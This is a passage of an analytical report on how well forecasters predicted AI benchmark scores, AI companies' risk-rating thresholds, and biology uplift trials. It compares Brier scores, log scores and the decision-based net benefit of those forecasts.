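| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

Epoch AI judged these forecasts by the size of their errors and concluded that they were mostly good, except on Cybench. The average error on the four tests with percentage scores supports this. It was about 10 points, compared with about 40 for a forecast of no change from the scores in the second column.

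Some of these errors depend heavily on when people answered the survey and on later corrections to test results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

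The Cybench error is partly excusable. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct starting score, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, so they were partly forecasting what companies would report.

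Cybench was the test most closely related to a dangerous capability, and its median forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If a company had promised new safeguards at any score between 62% and 82%, the forecast would have missed the crossing. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, so a threshold between 81% and 88% would have produced a false alarm.

A company that acts on probabilities would have fared better than these medians suggest. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained the actual score of 82%. If each range left a 10% chance above it and a 10% chance below it, at least 70% of these respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a score of 82% or higher. Most of their forecasts would therefore have led a company that acts at a 10% probability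 to prepare for that score, even though the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Some scores depend little on whether a forecast was too high or too low, as the survey's ranking of individuals also shows. Ajeya Cotra came third, although she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The company's 2023 framework had four ratings: low, medium, high and critical.

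| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Epoch AI called this a mixed record because the median was above 50% for two of the three increases and below 50% for the third. That judgement considers only which side of 50% each median fell on. The other scores in the next table are new calculations from Epoch AI's figures. The last two columns show how people who gave the same answer to every question would have scored.

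| Measure | Survey median | Always 50% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a "yes" is anything above 50%) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2575 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Net benefit at an action probability of 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit at an action probability of 40% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

By the Brier and log scores, the survey did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% each time. Its accuracy was two out of three. A company with an action probability of 10% would have acted on all three forecasts and been right each time.

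This perfect result is worth little, for two reasons. First, only the CBRN question concerned a rating that required safeguards. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had to reduce the risk before releasing a model rated high or critical, but not one whose rating had only risen from low to medium. Second, the 30% forecast for CBRN would have led to the right decision only for someone with an action probability of 30% or less.

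The other reason is that all three questions with an outcome ended in a yes. Someone who always predicts danger gets a perfect score on every measure in the table, so we cannot use these questions to tell skill from that strategy. The false-alarm rate and Peirce's score cannot be calculated, because both would require dividing by zero.

Whether the survey did better than always saying 50% depended on the persuasion question, which OpenAI's rewrite had made void. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its rating at medium, the threshold would not have been crossed, and the survey's Brier score would have been 0.233, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If OpenAI had raised the rating, the score would have been 0.283.

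An older argument about Metaculus had the same difficulty. Critics described its yes-or-no forecasts about AI as "near chance", while the site replied that their Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But if 29% of the questions had resolved yes, answering 29% every time would have scored 0.206. The base rate is therefore needed to judge how much skill a score of 0.207 reflects. Metaculus also reported that its forecasters did better on questions about quantities, which it scored with the CRPS.

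### Small forecasts on public sites

In January 2025, the combined forecast of six people on Metaculus for OpenAI's CBRN rating was 27%, and by July nine people put it at 40%. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after the release of GPT-5 in August, quoted a forecast of 65% from a forecasting platform. The Brier scores for these three forecasts are 0.53, 0.36 and 0.12.

For a company with an action probability of 20%, all three forecasts were equally good, and January's was the most useful because it left the most time to act. A company with an action probability of 50% would have acted only on the last forecast, with a few months of the year left.

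The same post quoted a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025, even though Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May. The forecasters presumably doubted that a precautionary step would count. They gave only a 7% chance to an announcement of ASL-4, the next level, and Anthropic made none that year. The ASL-4 forecast is one of the few about a company's danger levels to come due without the level being crossed. A company with an action probability of 10% would have correctly taken no action, while one with an action probability of 5% would have had a false alarm.

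Metaculus also asked when OpenAI would first report High and Critical models. On the cybersecurity question, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), a single forecaster gave 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. The first date was about two and a half months too late, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, on 5 February 2026. The second was almost eight months too late, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. A company that began preparing three months before the second forecast date would have started more than four months after that declaration.

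On the matching question about biology and chemistry, one forecaster gave 14 April 2026 as the date for High, which was at least three and a half months too late. These errors illustrate how a wrong date can affect a plan, but too few forecasts have come due to judge whether anyone is good at forecasting.

The thresholds for AI self-improvement attracted more interest. On Metaculus, 42 people gave a combined forecast of April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. Only two people there forecast Anthropic's old thresholds for automated research, and they expected the first crossing in August 2027. Anthropic replaced that threshold in February 2026, so the question may never have a clear answer.

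### OpenAI's own alarms about cybersecurity

OpenAI gave two public warnings before models received higher cybersecurity ratings in 2026. The first came in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Within two months of the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

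OpenAI's second warning, in August 2026, was that Astra might be Critical. It also proved correct, as InfoQ reports in *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), so the false-alarm ratio is zero. But even if only half of OpenAI's warnings were correct in the long run, two in a row would be correct a quarter of the time.

The count also depends on how OpenAI's December warning is read. If it meant that some model would soon reach High, it was a single correct alarm, and the false-alarm ratio is zero. If it was a separate alarm for "each new model", the alarms for all the models released between the warning and GPT-5.3-Codex were false, and the ratio is much higher. A scorer can't choose between these readings afterwards without favouring one side, so the question should specify in advance whether it concerns a particular model or the first model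 to cross the threshold.

Neither warning gave a probability, so no one can calculate a Brier score for them. Calculating their net benefit requires treating OpenAI's decision to act as a "yes".

### Virology: too late on the test, too early in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biology experts and generalist forecasters provides the clearest underestimate of a dangerous capability. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five virologist teams only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

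The Institute judged these forecasts by their error in date, which was more than four and a half years. Judging them by whether they correctly predicted if AI would match the virologists by the end of 2025 would give the same verdict, because anyone whose median was after 2030 should have said "no". The forecasts could do better if judged by the decisions they would lead to. A person whose median is 2031 might still give a 15% chance that AI would match the virologists by the end of 2025, which would be enough for a company that acts at 10%. The medians do not show how many participants gave a probability that high.

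The error mattered because the participants believed this ability would raise the risk of a catastrophe. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The median generalist's estimates were 0.38% and 0.7%. Since AI had already matched the virologists, anyone who trusted these conditional estimates should have moved to the higher figure years earlier than planned.

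Outcomes will not soon show which risk estimate was closer. The chance of twenty years without such an epidemic is 94% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 74% if it is 1.5%. Forecasts about test scores or laboratory trials can be checked much sooner.

One such check found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had access to the internet only, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Success meant completing all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results:

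| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would succeed, but four did, so it was about 22 percentage points too high. Parry and colleagues compared the medians with the results and also used a proper scoring rule for forecasts that state several percentiles. Superforecasters did best by both methods and made up 10 of the 15 top scorers, but the groups were small, so the differences are uncertain.

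Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards once 20% of novices with AI could complete the tasks. The median forecast of all 77 forecasters would have caused a false alarm, but the superforecasters' median would not. With a threshold of 10%, both medians would have caused one, and with a threshold of 30%, only the virologists' median would have. The superforecasters' smaller error helps a company only if its threshold falls between their median and another group's.

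The trial measured the success rate more precisely than AI's effect on it. It clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% would succeed, but with only nine successes across both groups, it does not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval.

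AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the test used in the virology study, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without it and about 22% for expert virologists. These scores support a forecast that AI would soon make novices dangerous, but the laboratory trial suggests that the forecast was premature. It is better to score against the outcome that matches the wording of the capability threshold, and a threshold about "making" a weapon is closer to the laboratory trial.

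The 65 forecasters who answered a second survey learned the trial's results, and their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial in those years would make it possible to score these two forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about dangers to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of these had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that two groups assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

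| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event that occurred, and each group as a single forecaster, the scores are:

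| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Net benefit at 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both groups score zero on accuracy, despite a large difference between them. A company with an action probability of 20% would have prepared for three of the four achievements if it had followed the experts, but only one if it had followed the superforecasters. A company with an action probability of 50% would have gained nothing from either group's forecasts.

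The Institute's own comparison covered all 38 questions, including many about climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Across those questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

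The two verdicts differ partly because the four AI questions all ended in surprising progress, and a comparison limited to such questions favours whoever expects the most progress. Someone who gave 90% to every dramatic development would have beaten both groups on these four. The complete set also contains predictions of rapid change that failed. For example, experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and their caution, which hurt them on the AI questions, brought them closer to the actual figure of 0.01 million.

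Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The success of the no-change method is misleading for a company worried about AI, because this method, unlike the trend method, can never raise an alarm, and its net benefit is therefore zero.

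Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend. The participants who were most and least accurate in the short run had similar views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so a good record of forecasting results on AI tests is not enough by itself to identify whom to trust about extinction.

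### Eighteen months of underestimates

In his October 2026 review, Todd judged forecasts mainly by whether progress was faster or slower than expected. For his own forecasts, he also checked whether the results fell inside the ranges he had given.

His clearest example is FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of his panel. Most groups of forecasters underestimated AI on this test, but the AI Digest's respondents did not. More than half a year before he made his forecast, they had predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

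Forecasts of mathematical discovery were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which is a Brier score of 0.86 if the event counts as having happened. His forecast would have been high enough to trigger action for someone with an action probability of 5%, but the size of the error suggests that this would have been luck.

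Todd did better when judged by his ranges. Three outcomes fell inside them, and his other two forecasts were much too low. His median forecast for the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and it seemed on track in October. Most forecasters had expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

Reviewing the forecasts before the end of the year makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for 31 December 2026 can be shown to be too low in April, but not too high until the year ends. At the time of the review, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies could still prove too high. This bias can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, but a scorer who wants a fair count of both kinds of error should wait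 until every forecast in the set is due.

How accurate a set of predictions looks can also depend on which quantity is measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had averaged about three-quarters of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*. But the scenario greatly underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company making $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

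Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies did best, though they were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. A company that prepared by their dates would have been ready on time or up to a year early, while one that followed the superforecasters would often have been late. If being late is much worse than a year of unnecessary precautions, the leaders' forecasts were more useful, even where another group's were closer to the actual dates. This advantage would shrink if the leaders had also predicted many dangerous abilities that never appeared, and a review of how quickly progress arrived doesn't count those false alarms.
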